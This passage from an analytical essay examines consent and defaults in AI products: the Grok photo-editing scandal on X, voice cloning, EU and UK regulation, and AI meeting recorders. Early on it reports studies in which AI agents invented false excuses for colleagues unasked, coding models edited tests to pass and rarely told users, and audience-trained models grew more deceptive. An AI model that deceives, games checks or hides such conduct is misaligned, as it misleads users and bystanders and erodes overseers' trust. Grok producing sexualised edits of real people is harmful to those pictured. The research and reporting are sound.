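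Later researchers have mostly built on the work instead of repeating it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) cites the results but models a different process, in which people's choice of AI agents gradually changes which moral preferences are common. The most relevant new experiment is in *Trilemma* (2026), where Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi put newer agents in a simulated office. Each agent had to settle its employee's place in a work plan, with only a broad instruction to handle the matter. Taraz and colleagues took the idea from a real case in which an agent, asked about a gym waiting list, cancelled a stranger's booking.

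Private messages in the simulation showed that two women, Alice and Carol, each wanted to avoid a colleague who had harassed them. The plan required one of them to work with him, and another agent kept asking for reasons. Of the 135 agents that tried to fulfill this wish and ran on open-weight models (which anyone can download), 107 gave colleagues false or misleading explanations, such as an invented scheduling problem, although nobody had asked them to deceive anyone.

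The agent was partly right to be loyal to Alice, who had good reason to avoid the man and to keep that reason private. But it could have declined to explain without saying anything false. The deception could also have hurt Carol, who would have had to work with him if it had succeeded. The researchers deliberately closed off the easy ways out, so the 79% rate is not a reliable estimate for ordinary offices. The result does show that a vague instruction can lead to dishonesty that the user neither wants nor knows about, which the die-roll experiments could not show.

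Users may not find out afterwards either. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave language models programming tasks that they could not complete honestly. Three of the models cheated 264 times, for instance by editing the test meant to check their work. They clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of those cases.

### Models trained to win an audience

A model can also become more deceptive because of what its developer rewards, even when users ask for the same things. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3‑8B and Llama‑3.1‑8B, to sell products, win votes for candidates and attract likes on social media. In each task, a model wrote two competing messages from the same source, such as a product description. GPT‑4o mini played 20 audience members, who compared the messages and gave their reasons. El and Zou then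 trained the model to write the kind of message most of this audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50%. The last column gives the share of messages that GPT‑4o flagged for misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other tasks).

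| Task and model | Gain, percentage points | Flagged messages, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay faithful to their sources. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. In another, it changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

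The paper's headline figures make the trade-off between sales and honesty look worse than its table does. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in every thousand. The paper pairs this with a 6.3% gain in sales from the other training method, under which misrepresentation rose by 5.7%.

The evidence has other weak points. The disinformation test checked only for numbers in a message that were missing from the source. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar traits instead of by short biographies, misrepresentation in sales still rose, but disinformation in elections did not change on average. They compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so some of the rise may come from retraining itself rather than competition. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions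 to the originals in 520 of 925 choices, but nobody measured whether the descriptions misled them.

In El and Zou's experiment, training changed the model while the request stayed the same. The dial was part of the interface and changed what people requested, and the program did as they asked. An honest shopkeeper who used the trained sales model could mislead customers without meaning to. Clearer labels or a more explicit request would not necessarily help, since the models already had instructions to be truthful. The developer would have to reward accuracy as well as sales, or check for false claims before releasing the model.

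The experiment also suggests that measuring outsiders' reactions does not protect them unless somebody also checks whether the message is true. The audience's approval was the only measure of success, and the models still became more deceptive, because people can prefer a claim without knowing that it is false. Product teams' failure to measure these reactions may therefore not fully explain the harm to outsiders.

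Companies can also add friction at this stage. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models through the company's service, the service rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

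## One-click editing of other people's photographs on X

In the last week of 2025, X, Elon Musk's social network, gave its users a button for altering other people's photographs with Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. Over the next two weeks, users obtained millions of sexualised images, many made from photographs of women who had not agreed to it and some from photographs of children. Grok's compliance did far more serious harm than that of the model in the delegated cheating experiments, which cost a charity a few cents.

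These users typed what they wanted, often in a public reply to the person in the picture, whereas people using the profit dial could give a vague instruction. A wish to avoid stating a shameful request therefore explains little here. The main causes must be the steps that X removed and the requests that Grok fulfilled.

### What X changed, and when

Grok could already make sexual images; xAI had added a "Spicy Mode" for them in August 2025, according to TechSpot. Anyone could also already alter a stranger's photograph by downloading it from X and uploading it to an image generator, as 80 Level's *Twitter/X Now Lets Anyone AI-Edit Your Images, And There's No Opting Out* points out. The new feature reduced this to a single click and a typed request.

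On X's website, an "Edit image" icon appeared when a user held the cursor over a photograph. Clicking it opened a text box, and Grok returned the altered picture, as PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) describes. Anyone could also ask Grok's public account on X to alter a picture. The account then posted the result for everyone to see, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026).

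Accounts of the launch date differ. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit that studies online abuse, dates the feature to 29 December, but PiunikaWeb (2025) described it as already available on 25 December, the day Musk promoted it. Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025) reported a day later that it had spread from the app to the website. X probably introduced it in stages.

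| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | xAI adds Spicy Mode to Grok |
| 25–29 December | The edit button reaches users of X |
| 31 December | Musk posts two pictures altered with Grok, and requests surge |
| 8–9 January 2026 | X restricts Grok's image-making to paying users |
| 14 January | X blocks Grok's account from putting real people in revealing clothing |

The block of 14 January applied to paying users as well, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X stopped Grok's account from altering photographs in this way worldwide, but stopped it from generating such pictures of real people only where they are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still fulfilled some for other close-fitting clothes. The restrictions did not cover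 Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

### What the person in the photograph could do

When the feature launched, X did not ask permission from the person in a photograph or the person who had posted it, and it sent no notification when somebody else edited it. PiunikaWeb found no setting to prevent such edits. Owners could avoid them by keeping their pictures off X, and some artists said they would stop posting there, but this did not help people whose friends or employers had posted photographs of them.

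X later added a switch that lets people block Grok from altering a picture they upload. According to Social Media Today, the switch is on the upload screen, so it is easy to find. But it only stops people from requesting an edit by mentioning Grok in a reply, and Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* notes that a determined user has plenty of other ways to edit the picture. Editing also remains allowed by default, so uploaders have to turn on the block themselves.

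More fundamentally, X gave the switch to the uploader, who is often not the person in the picture. A bystander or a child in a class photograph has no setting that covers the photo. As with the address books in the messaging example, their protection depends on whether other people think to protect them.

People who ask Grok to edit their own photographs have not agreed to the edits other users request. The research group AI Forensics examined the requests behind some of the pictures for *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). It reported that in many of the cases involving minors, teenagers had posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for something harmless, and other users had then added their own requests, to which the teenagers were third parties.

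### How many images there were

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had produced between 29 December and 8 January, and classified them with the help of AI. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* sets out. Scaled up, this gives

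(12,995 / 20,000) × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

sexualised images in 11 days. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

Sampling error matters little for the larger figure, which could be off by around 30,000 in either direction. It matters more for the figure for children, which rests on only 101 images in the sample, each standing for about 230. Even if the centre classified every image correctly, the 95% range for that figure runs from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

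The classification is a bigger source of doubt. The centre counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so the total mixes severe abuse with images that would be unremarkable if the person had wanted them. It also did not examine the users' requests or the original photographs, according to the news aggregator Newswav. It therefore could not tell whether an image showed a real person, whether Grok had made the original more revealing, or whether the person had agreed.

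The New York Times made a separate count. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January, and another to judge whether they were sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. Two other estimates help to put the results in context:

| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Sexualised images of adults or children | 65% |
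| New York Times | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% |
| AI Forensics | more than 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |

The newspaper put the total at 1.8 million or more over nine days. This is close to the centre's figure for women, which The Independent gives as almost two million over 11 days. The agreement supports the centre's figure, which a sceptic might suspect is exaggerated because the centre and Musk are opponents. He sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech and lost, though an appeal was pending in January.

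The number of children is less certain. AI Forensics manually identified 30 images of young girls or women in minimal clothing in a set about as large as the centre's. It used different criteria, so the two results do not contradict each other, but they suggest that the count depends heavily on how researchers judge age and clothing. Later writers sometimes state the figure too firmly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the centre's number is a central estimate, not a minimum, of sexualised images that seemed to show children, and it is not a legal classification.

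Nobody knows how many of the adults were real people who objected. Even if only one in ten of the newspaper's 1.8 million images showed such a person, that would be 180,000 images. For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite research on Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material about real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is rough because a video takes more work than a picture, but the scale on X was clearly unusual.

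### Whether the button caused the harm

The edit button does not by itself explain the surge in images from Grok, although the two came close together. In the nine days before 31 December, Grok's account posted 311,762 images, and at least some users had the button for most of that time. In the next nine days, the account posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many. On 31 December, Musk posted his two altered pictures, one of them of himself in a bikini, to his enormous audience. Conger and colleagues trace the surge in interest to those posts.

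The counts also don't separate images made with the button from images users requested by mentioning Grok, so the button's own contribution is unknown. But with either method, users didn't have to save the photograph, find another service and upload it there. Ease of use therefore helps explain how a joke could draw mass participation within days.

X also removed the separate step of publishing the image, which has attracted less attention. Somebody who makes a fake image with a separate app gets a private file and must then decide whether to publish it. When a user asked Grok's account for an edit, the account posted the result automatically, usually where the victim and her followers could see it. The user had one less chance to reconsider, and each picture showed other users that they could do the same.

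The number of images fell significantly after the restriction to paying users, which is some evidence that obstacles matter. The drop may be partly due to public outcry and fading novelty, which came at the same time. Requiring payment keeps out people who are unwilling to pay, whatever they intend to do. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who said that users had turned her photographs into explicit images, told Fortune (2026) that many of the accounts targeting her already had paid status. "It's not effective at all," she said, and called the change a money grab.

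Grok's written rules, which Ars Technica examined in *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”*, partly explain why it produced the images. Ease of use does not, because an equally convenient button could have led to a refusal whenever somebody asked for a sexualised version of a real person. Under the rules, Grok was to "assume good intent" when users requested images of young women, and not to suppose the worst without evidence. Nor was it to treat words such as "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily meaning that somebody was under age. The same rules banned any request with a clear intention to exploit children sexually, and gave that ban priority over all other instructions, according to Briefly's digest of the article.

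Assuming good intent is sensible for questions about medicines, since most people who ask are harmless and a chatbot that suspected them all would be useless. It works less well for edits of photographs, because a mistaken refusal affects the user but a mistaken edit harms the person in the picture. A request to change a woman's clothes also reads the same whether she or a stranger typed it, and the photograph seldom shows which. The instruction to assume good intent, which users never saw on a settings page, was thus another default that favoured the account holder.

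The change of 14 January is the best evidence that content limits could have prevented much of the harm. The button, the public account and most of the users were the same as before, but Grok's account stopped responding to most requests for bikinis. X needed only two weeks to introduce this limit, so it could presumably have done so before the launch. However, Reuters found in early February that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when the user had stated that those people did not consent, as Claims Journal's *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) recounts. A screen asking users whether the person had agreed would have achieved nothing in those cases, since users had already given Grok that information.

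Some of the harm would have happened under any default, because people determined to humiliate someone had other tools. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the trade in such images on the network goes well beyond Grok, and quotes a post inviting readers to see a neighbour or a girl they know without clothes. But it is hard to believe that most of the users who joined in during those nine days would have looked for another tool. Launching with the January limits in place would very probably have prevented most of the images and spared many of the victims, though not those whom someone was determined to humiliate.

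Such limits also do little to hinder honest users. In the earlier worked example, where 2% of uses did harm, the consent check prevented about 13 harmless uses for every harm it stopped. If one in ten of the sexualised images of women on X harmed an unwilling person, about 4% of uses did harm, and the figure falls to about six. A targeted block prevents far fewer harmless uses, because it doesn't affect someone who wants to remove a lamp post from a holiday photograph. It does stop adults from making revealing pictures of themselves on X, which is a real loss of freedom, but they can use another service.

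X would have looked successful to anyone who checked only its user figures. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history without mentioning the images.

### The argument that users are responsible

In the first days, X blamed its users. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that X promised through its safety account to remove illegal material, suspend the people behind it and work with the police, but did not apologize or announce any changes to Grok. A spokesperson said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In July 2026, xAI sued an American it accused of using Grok to make images of child sexual abuse.

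Users who deliberately chose the photographs and typed the requests deserve blame, and punishing them may deter others. But their responsibility does not cancel anyone else's. The comparison with uploading is misleading because someone who uploads an illegal picture already has one, while Grok made the picture on request and its account published it. A victim who has to identify thousands of users and report them one at a time also gets her remedy after the image has spread. St. Clair objected to the January restriction partly because it left this burden on victims and the police.

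The company also seems to have assigned few people to prevent misuse. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

### What a consent check can look like

Companies that sell voice cloning face a similar choice. Their software copies a person's voice from a recording and uses it to read out anything the customer types. This is useful for dubbing and for people who are losing their speech, but fraudsters can use it to impersonate a relative in trouble. Some companies ask for evidence that the speaker has agreed, while others take the customer's word for it.

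In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports published a comparison of six voice-cloning products. Four of them let its researchers clone a voice from publicly available recordings: ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify. These four asked customers to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to copy the voice. The other two set technical obstacles. Descript required a recorded statement of consent and built the clone from that recording, while Resemble AI required audio recorded on the spot for a customer's first clone.

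The box and the recorded statement each add a few seconds for an honest customer cloning their own voice, but only the statement requires the speaker to take part. The box may still deter some dishonest customers, because ticking it falsely means telling an explicit lie, and people in the die-roll experiments cheated less when they had to do that. It will not stop a fraudster who is already willing to lie. A recorded statement is much harder to get from an unwilling person, though someone might try to defeat it with spliced or synthetic audio. Requiring one also rules out some harmless projects, such as restoring a dead actor's voice with the family's blessing.

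Photographs lack an equally simple test. A service could compare the faces in a photograph with a live picture of the user, but this would mean collecting sensitive data from everybody to catch a minority, and it would fail for group photographs. Refusing all sexualised edits of real people is easier and does not require the company to judge anyone's consent.

The results describe the six voice-cloning products as they were in early 2025, and the market has since changed. Meta, for example, bought the company behind PlayHT later that year. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has also required providers whose generative systems were on the EU market before August to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers of newer systems already had to do so. The marks should make fakes easier to trace, but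 the requirement does not include getting the speaker's consent, and a person who answers a fraudulent telephone call cannot hear the marks.

### Regulators and the courts

Nearly a year after the images appeared, no authority in Britain or at EU level had announced a final decision against X over them. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its investigation on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act, which requires online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom concluded in February that it had no jurisdiction over xAI in this investigation, and began an audit in which its researchers tested X and Grok through their own accounts.

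On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its investigation to whether X protects people in Britain from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and images of child sexual abuse. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that Ofcom had found a fault in the controls meant to keep children from pornography on X, unrelated to the reports about Grok, and that the company had fixed it. Ofcom then set aside the duties specific to children without making findings on them. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It has not yet issued a provisional notice, and it promised another update before the end of the year.

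The Act covers a chatbot only if the service lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornography, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. It therefore applies more easily to pictures on a social network than to a tool that gives them to one user in private, even though that user can immediately publish them elsewhere.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to look for serious risks in their own services and reduce them. This duty could make up for what a company's user figures leave out, but only if the company assesses the right things. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok, although X had built it into the site. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The reports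 also treated the protection of minors mostly as checking ages and controlling what young users could reach, though a child whose photograph an adult alters may not use X at all. The Commission's case was still open in early December 2026, and Vergnolle wants it to establish that a platform must assess the services it integrates.

In June 2026, Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British parliament, announced that she was suing xAI after users made sexualised images of her with Grok (ABC News, *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company*, 2026). She alleges misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law, and argues that Grok's design and training made the images possible. She is also asking the High Court to order permanent technical measures to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*,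 describes the case as a test of an AI company's liability for what its system produces.

The company, now called SpaceXSI, denies liability in a defence dated 29 October. It argues that it removed the images that broke its terms, and that the rest cannot infringe Asato's privacy because reasonable viewers would recognise them as fictitious. It also argues that it did not determine what users asked for. Asato replied that the company admits to having built the model, rewritten users' requests to add graphic details, and published the results from an account it controls, as Claims Journal reports.

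The court has not ruled on any of this. If the system did add details that users had not requested, the argument that users alone are responsible is much weaker. The defence about fictitious images also doesn't address much of the harm, because viewers who know a picture is fake can still join in humiliating the person it shows.

### The ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The consent has to come from the person shown, and Jarovsky quotes the requirement that it be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", which a box ticked by the user would hardly satisfy.

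The ban also reaches products that their makers did not design for abuse. A provider breaks the rule if such material is the system's purpose. It also breaks the rule if both of these conditions hold:

- the system's design or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes
- the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report

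The safeguards can include safe prompt design and abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. A person or firm using the system breaks the rule only if their purpose is to make the forbidden material.

This test fits the Grok case well because it concerns the product's design and does not excuse a provider just because users typed the requests. A company that launched a similar button today with no limit on sexual edits would struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable. It also could not rely on the word "fictitious" in quite the way SpaceXSI does in London, since the European text requires that the material be realistic and the person identifiable, and does not mention whether viewers believe it.

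However, the ban is narrower than the outcry that led to it. It covers intimate parts and sexually explicit activities, while the estimate of three million images also counted swimwear and underwear. An unknown and possibly large share of those images would remain lawful under this rule, even if the person pictured objected. Enforcement may also be uneven, because each member state has to appoint an authority to oversee the Act. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament warned in the week before the ban took effect that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework.

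## Meeting recorders and camera glasses

The EU's ban on nudification tools requires consent from the person in the picture, whatever the user has declared. California similarly requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it. AI note-takers make this rule easy to break because one person can switch on a recorder for a whole meeting, and the company that makes it often leaves that person to get the others' consent.

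### What a note-taker does by default

Otter, an American company with more than 25 million users, sells one of the best-known note-takers. Users can connect their calendar when they sign up, and the software searches it for links to Zoom, Google Meet and Microsoft Teams calls. It joins each call as an extra participant, known as a *bot*, and sends everyone's speech to Otter's servers, which transcribe it. Otter can then send the transcript to other people in the meeting and use the recording to improve its own AI models.

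The table shows who controls each step. The row on sharing comes from the University of Waterloo's *Stop Otter.ai from joining meetings and sharing transcripts*, and the other rows are based on the complaint in the lawsuit *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025).

| Step | Default | Who has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the call | The bot joins calls on a connected calendar | The host, but not if the host has linked an Otter account |
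| Notice before the call | Off | The account holder |
| Sharing the transcript | On | The account holder |
| Training Otter's models | On | The account holder |

The other participants have no say at any step, though they can leave the call or ask the host to remove the bot.

Account holders may not be fully in control either. A teacher at Carleton College in Minnesota reported that Otter had joined a call uninvited, and that only an emailed transcript revealed it. Vosburg (2026), in *An Uninvited Guest*, tested the product for the college and could not reproduce this. In his tests, the bot announced itself and the host had to let it in. However, he could record a call through Otter's browser extension without the other participants being notified.

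Vosburg concluded that somebody had probably chosen to record at some point, perhaps long before. In his view, the default settings "prioritize convenience over consent". A person who tried Otter a year ago and never opened it again may still be sending a bot to every meeting. Those recordings do not benefit even the account holder, who has forgotten about them.

The same design helps the company grow. San José State University's *Third-party AI “Assistants” in Zoom* warns staff that they have to sign up for one of these services to read its transcript, and that the service then starts joining their own meetings.

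Granola, a newer product, has no bot. It picks up sound from the user's own microphone and speakers, so the other participants see nothing unusual. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) quotes Granola advertising this as an advantage: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Users can turn on a chat message or a mark on their video to tell the others, but both are off by default.

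Granola also uses anonymised meeting data from its free and business plans to improve its models unless the user opts out. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) points out that the other participants cannot opt out, because the setting belongs to an account they don't have. Granola says it does not keep the audio, which reduces the risk from a leak, but a transcript of what everyone said remains.

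### One call, two states

American law on recording varies from state to state. Under a *one-party* rule, a person may record a conversation if one participant agrees, and that participant can be the person recording. Under an *all-party* rule, every participant has to agree.

Suppose Anna in Minneapolis holds a confidential video call with Ben in Los Angeles, and her AI note-taker records it without his knowledge. Federal and Minnesota law follow the one-party rule, so Anna's consent is normally enough. California requires Ben's consent too, so the recording could be unlawful there even if it is lawful in Minnesota. Brewer's lawyers propose to represent anyone who was in California when Otter recorded them. That would include Ben if Anna used Otter, even though she hosted the call from another state. The safe course for Anna is to follow the stricter rule and ask Ben for his consent.

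Under the federal rule, one person's consent does not count if the purpose of the recording is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. People suing the makers of note-takers argue that breaking California's privacy law is such a wrong. Barnes & Thornburg's lawyers doubt this argument will succeed, because the federal appeals court that covers California has required a wrongful purpose beyond the recording itself.

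A note-taker also brings a third party into Anna's call, the company whose servers receive the sound. If she had used a tape recorder, its manufacturer would have learned nothing. The main dispute in the litigation against Otter is whether the company is more like that manufacturer or a stranger listening in on the call.

### *Brewer v. Otter.ai*

Justin Brewer, a Californian with no Otter account, joined a Zoom meeting on 24 February 2025 in which someone else used Otter. In August 2025 he sued the company in a federal court in California on behalf of everyone in his position, and the court later combined his case with three similar ones.

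Besides objecting to being recorded, Brewer says he had no reason to suspect that Otter itself, rather than the person using it, would obtain and keep what he said, or train its models on it. A visible bot does not solve this problem, because people can see from it that somebody wants notes, but not what the company will do with the recording. A customer who phoned a Chipotle restaurant makes a similar argument in another case that Bleicher and Landis describe. She heard that the call would be recorded, but not that the AI company SoundHound was receiving it and would use it to improve its models.

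Brewer sued under the federal Wiretap Act and two sections of the California Invasion of Privacy Act. Section 631 prohibits intercepting a conversation in transit, and section 632 prohibits recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. He also brought claims under computer-hacking and general privacy law.

Otter's privacy policy told account holders to make sure they had any necessary permission from "co-workers, friends or other third parties". Brewer argues that the company was trying to pass its own legal duty to its customers. He also points out that Read.ai, a competitor, lets any participant stop a recording, even one who doesn't use Read.ai. This is good evidence that Otter could have given outsiders more control. But a stop button has not satisfied everyone. UC Today's *When the Meeting Ended, Otter Kept Listening* (2026) reports that three American universities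 have banned Read.ai from their Zoom and Teams meetings.

Otter says its customers make the recordings. "Otter does not initiate recordings on its own," a representative told Gizmodo, and the terms of service make users responsible for getting permission, the representative said (*Otter.ai Sued for Allegedly Recording Work Calls Without Consent*). In court, Otter argued that it merely provides a service to the account holder and that nobody had suffered a real injury. MLex's *Otter.ai files reply in support of dismissing US privacy claims* (2026) quotes its objection that the plaintiffs had not plausibly claimed to have disclosed anything private. The plaintiffs replied that Otter had recorded job interviews and medical consultations, sometimes after participants had tried to turn it off, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs defend US privacy claims against Otter.ai* (2026).

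In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee allowed the main claims against Otter.ai to continue. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that she found it plausible that recording and keeping private conversations without consent had injured the plaintiffs. She dismissed the hacking claims and some narrower ones, but let the plaintiffs amend them. *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that several plaintiffs had also failed to show that they could reasonably expect privacy. A plaintiff who calls a conversation confidential has to give some detail of what it was about.

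The judge decided only that the plaintiffs would have a case against Otter if their allegations were true. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs may argue that Otter was an eavesdropper, because they plausibly allege that it used the conversations for its own commercial purposes, but they still have to prove it. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) overstates the ruling by describing it as a finding that Otter was an eavesdropper.

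That reasoning makes the training default legally important. A company that only transcribes a call can more plausibly argue that it is the customer's tool. A company could therefore escape liability under section 631 by giving up training, even if nobody asked the other participants about the recording. Section 632 would remain an obstacle, but only for confidential conversations.

A lawsuit against Google in the same court shows how much an outsider's position differs from a user's. Gmail users objected that Google had switched on AI features by default. In July 2026 the judge dismissed their complaint, partly because they had not shown any concrete harm. Bleicher and Landis report that the judge also refused to let them seek an injunction because they could turn the features off themselves, an option Brewer did not have.

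### Voiceprints

Fireflies, another maker of note-takers, is being sued in Illinois on a different claim. Its software can recognise who is speaking, and the plaintiffs say it does so by making voiceprints. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* explains that a *voiceprint* is a set of measurements of someone's pitch, tone and rhythm of speech that can identify them. Illinois's biometric data law requires companies to give notice and get written consent before collecting one.

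The plaintiff in *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI*, filed in December 2025, attended an online meeting hosted by an Illinois non-profit that had enabled Fireflies' software (Workplace Privacy Report, *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy*, 2026). She alleges that Fireflies made and kept voiceprints of participants, including non-users, without written consent or a public policy on when it would destroy the voiceprints (National Law Review, *Illinois BIPA Suit Targets AI Note‑Takers*, 2026). The case was still pending in August 2026, when Judge Lee let a similar claim against Otter go ahead.

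Fireflies says in its *Updates to Our Privacy Policy, Terms of Service & Data Processing Addendum* (2026) that it does not train AI models on meeting content. If so, the main argument against Otter does not apply to Fireflies, but the voiceprint claim does. Even after a recording is deleted, a voiceprint may let a company recognise the same person in later meetings with other customers.

### What would be lost without recorders

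Some of the benefits of note-takers go to people other than the account holder. A deaf participant can read along, someone who missed the meeting can catch up, and nobody has to stop listening to write. According to Epstein Becker Green's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy*, health providers at a conference in January 2026 credited software that listens to appointments with reducing the time clinicians spend on notes. They were describing tools they had already adopted, so this is weak evidence of how much time the software saves.

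An accurate record can also protect the weaker side. Lindsay Waninger, a scientist in New Jersey, lost her job in a video meeting with three colleagues in February 2025. Fireflies kept transcribing after she left and then gave her the transcript. According to Clifford Chance, the transcript showed that one participant hoped to replace her with "a relatively strapping young man". She sued for sex discrimination in August 2026.

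In an earlier case, the engineer Alex Bilzerian had a Zoom call with a venture capital firm. Otter then emailed him a transcript that included several hours of the investors' private conversation after the call, in which they discussed what he called "cooked metrics". UC Today reports that the deal fell through.

In both cases, automatic recording and sharing gave an outsider valuable information and embarrassed the people on the other side. A prompt asking everyone to agree might have reminded the speakers to be careful, and Waninger would then have had no transcript. But accidental sharing is unreliable protection because it depends on somebody forgetting about the recorder, and the same default could just as easily send a patient's or a job applicant's private remarks to the wrong person.

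### Asking everyone

Several products already tell the other participants about the recording or ask their permission. A notice is the mildest approach. Lim's *How to turn on automated chat notifications for the team* explains that the note-taker Tactiq posts a message in the meeting chat by default. Letter AI's *Letter Call Recorder Recording Disclosure Options* describes a recorder that by default emails everyone on the invitation about 15 minutes before the call, which at least gives them time to object before they have said anything.

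Google Meet and Webex can also require each participant to agree. Google introduced this option in May 2026 for notes, recordings and transcripts, but it is off until an organisation's administrator enables it (Google Workspace, *Require explicit consent for Take Notes with Gemini, recordings, and transcripts*, 2026). Webex's similar feature is also off by default (Webex, *Require explicit consent before meeting attendees are recorded*). People seldom change defaults, so most meetings on either service probably take place without this requirement.

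Nobody appears to have measured the burden of these prompts, but a rough calculation suggests that clicking is a minor part of it. If each person takes as long as participants took to answer a cookie banner in the experiment by Farronato and colleagues, eight people spend about a minute in total.

Refusals could matter more, because the chance of at least one grows with the number of people asked, as it did for uploads in the address-book example. Suppose each person independently has a 5% chance of refusing, a rate invented for illustration. At least one person would then refuse in about 34% of meetings where eight people are asked, and in about 64% where twenty are. If one refusal stops the recording, a user who depends on transcripts would often have to go without one. The software could instead leave out the speech of anyone who refuses, but the transcript would then have gaps.

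Real refusal rates may be much lower, partly because some people don't feel free to refuse. A job applicant can hardly say no to the interviewer's recorder. Asking everyone for consent works best between equals, and elsewhere the consent may mean little. Limits on what the company keeps and trains on would help the applicant more, because they don't require anybody to object.

Microsoft has given meeting organisers more control over outside bots. Teams now detects these bots, labels them "Unverified" and keeps them out until the organiser admits them. UC Today reports that this is on by default, and Microsoft (2026) planned to finish introducing it by October 2026. The change should stop forgotten accounts from sending bots into other people's meetings unnoticed. However, it doesn't protect the other participants if the organiser admits a bot, and it can't detect a recorder like Granola that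 never joins the call. Making visible bots harder to use may also encourage people to switch to hidden recorders.

### Camera glasses

Meeting software could ask the listed participants for permission to record. Camera glasses worn in the street, like doorbell cameras, record people whose names and addresses the device does not have. Meta's Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses therefore rely on a small light on the frame to show that the wearer is recording.

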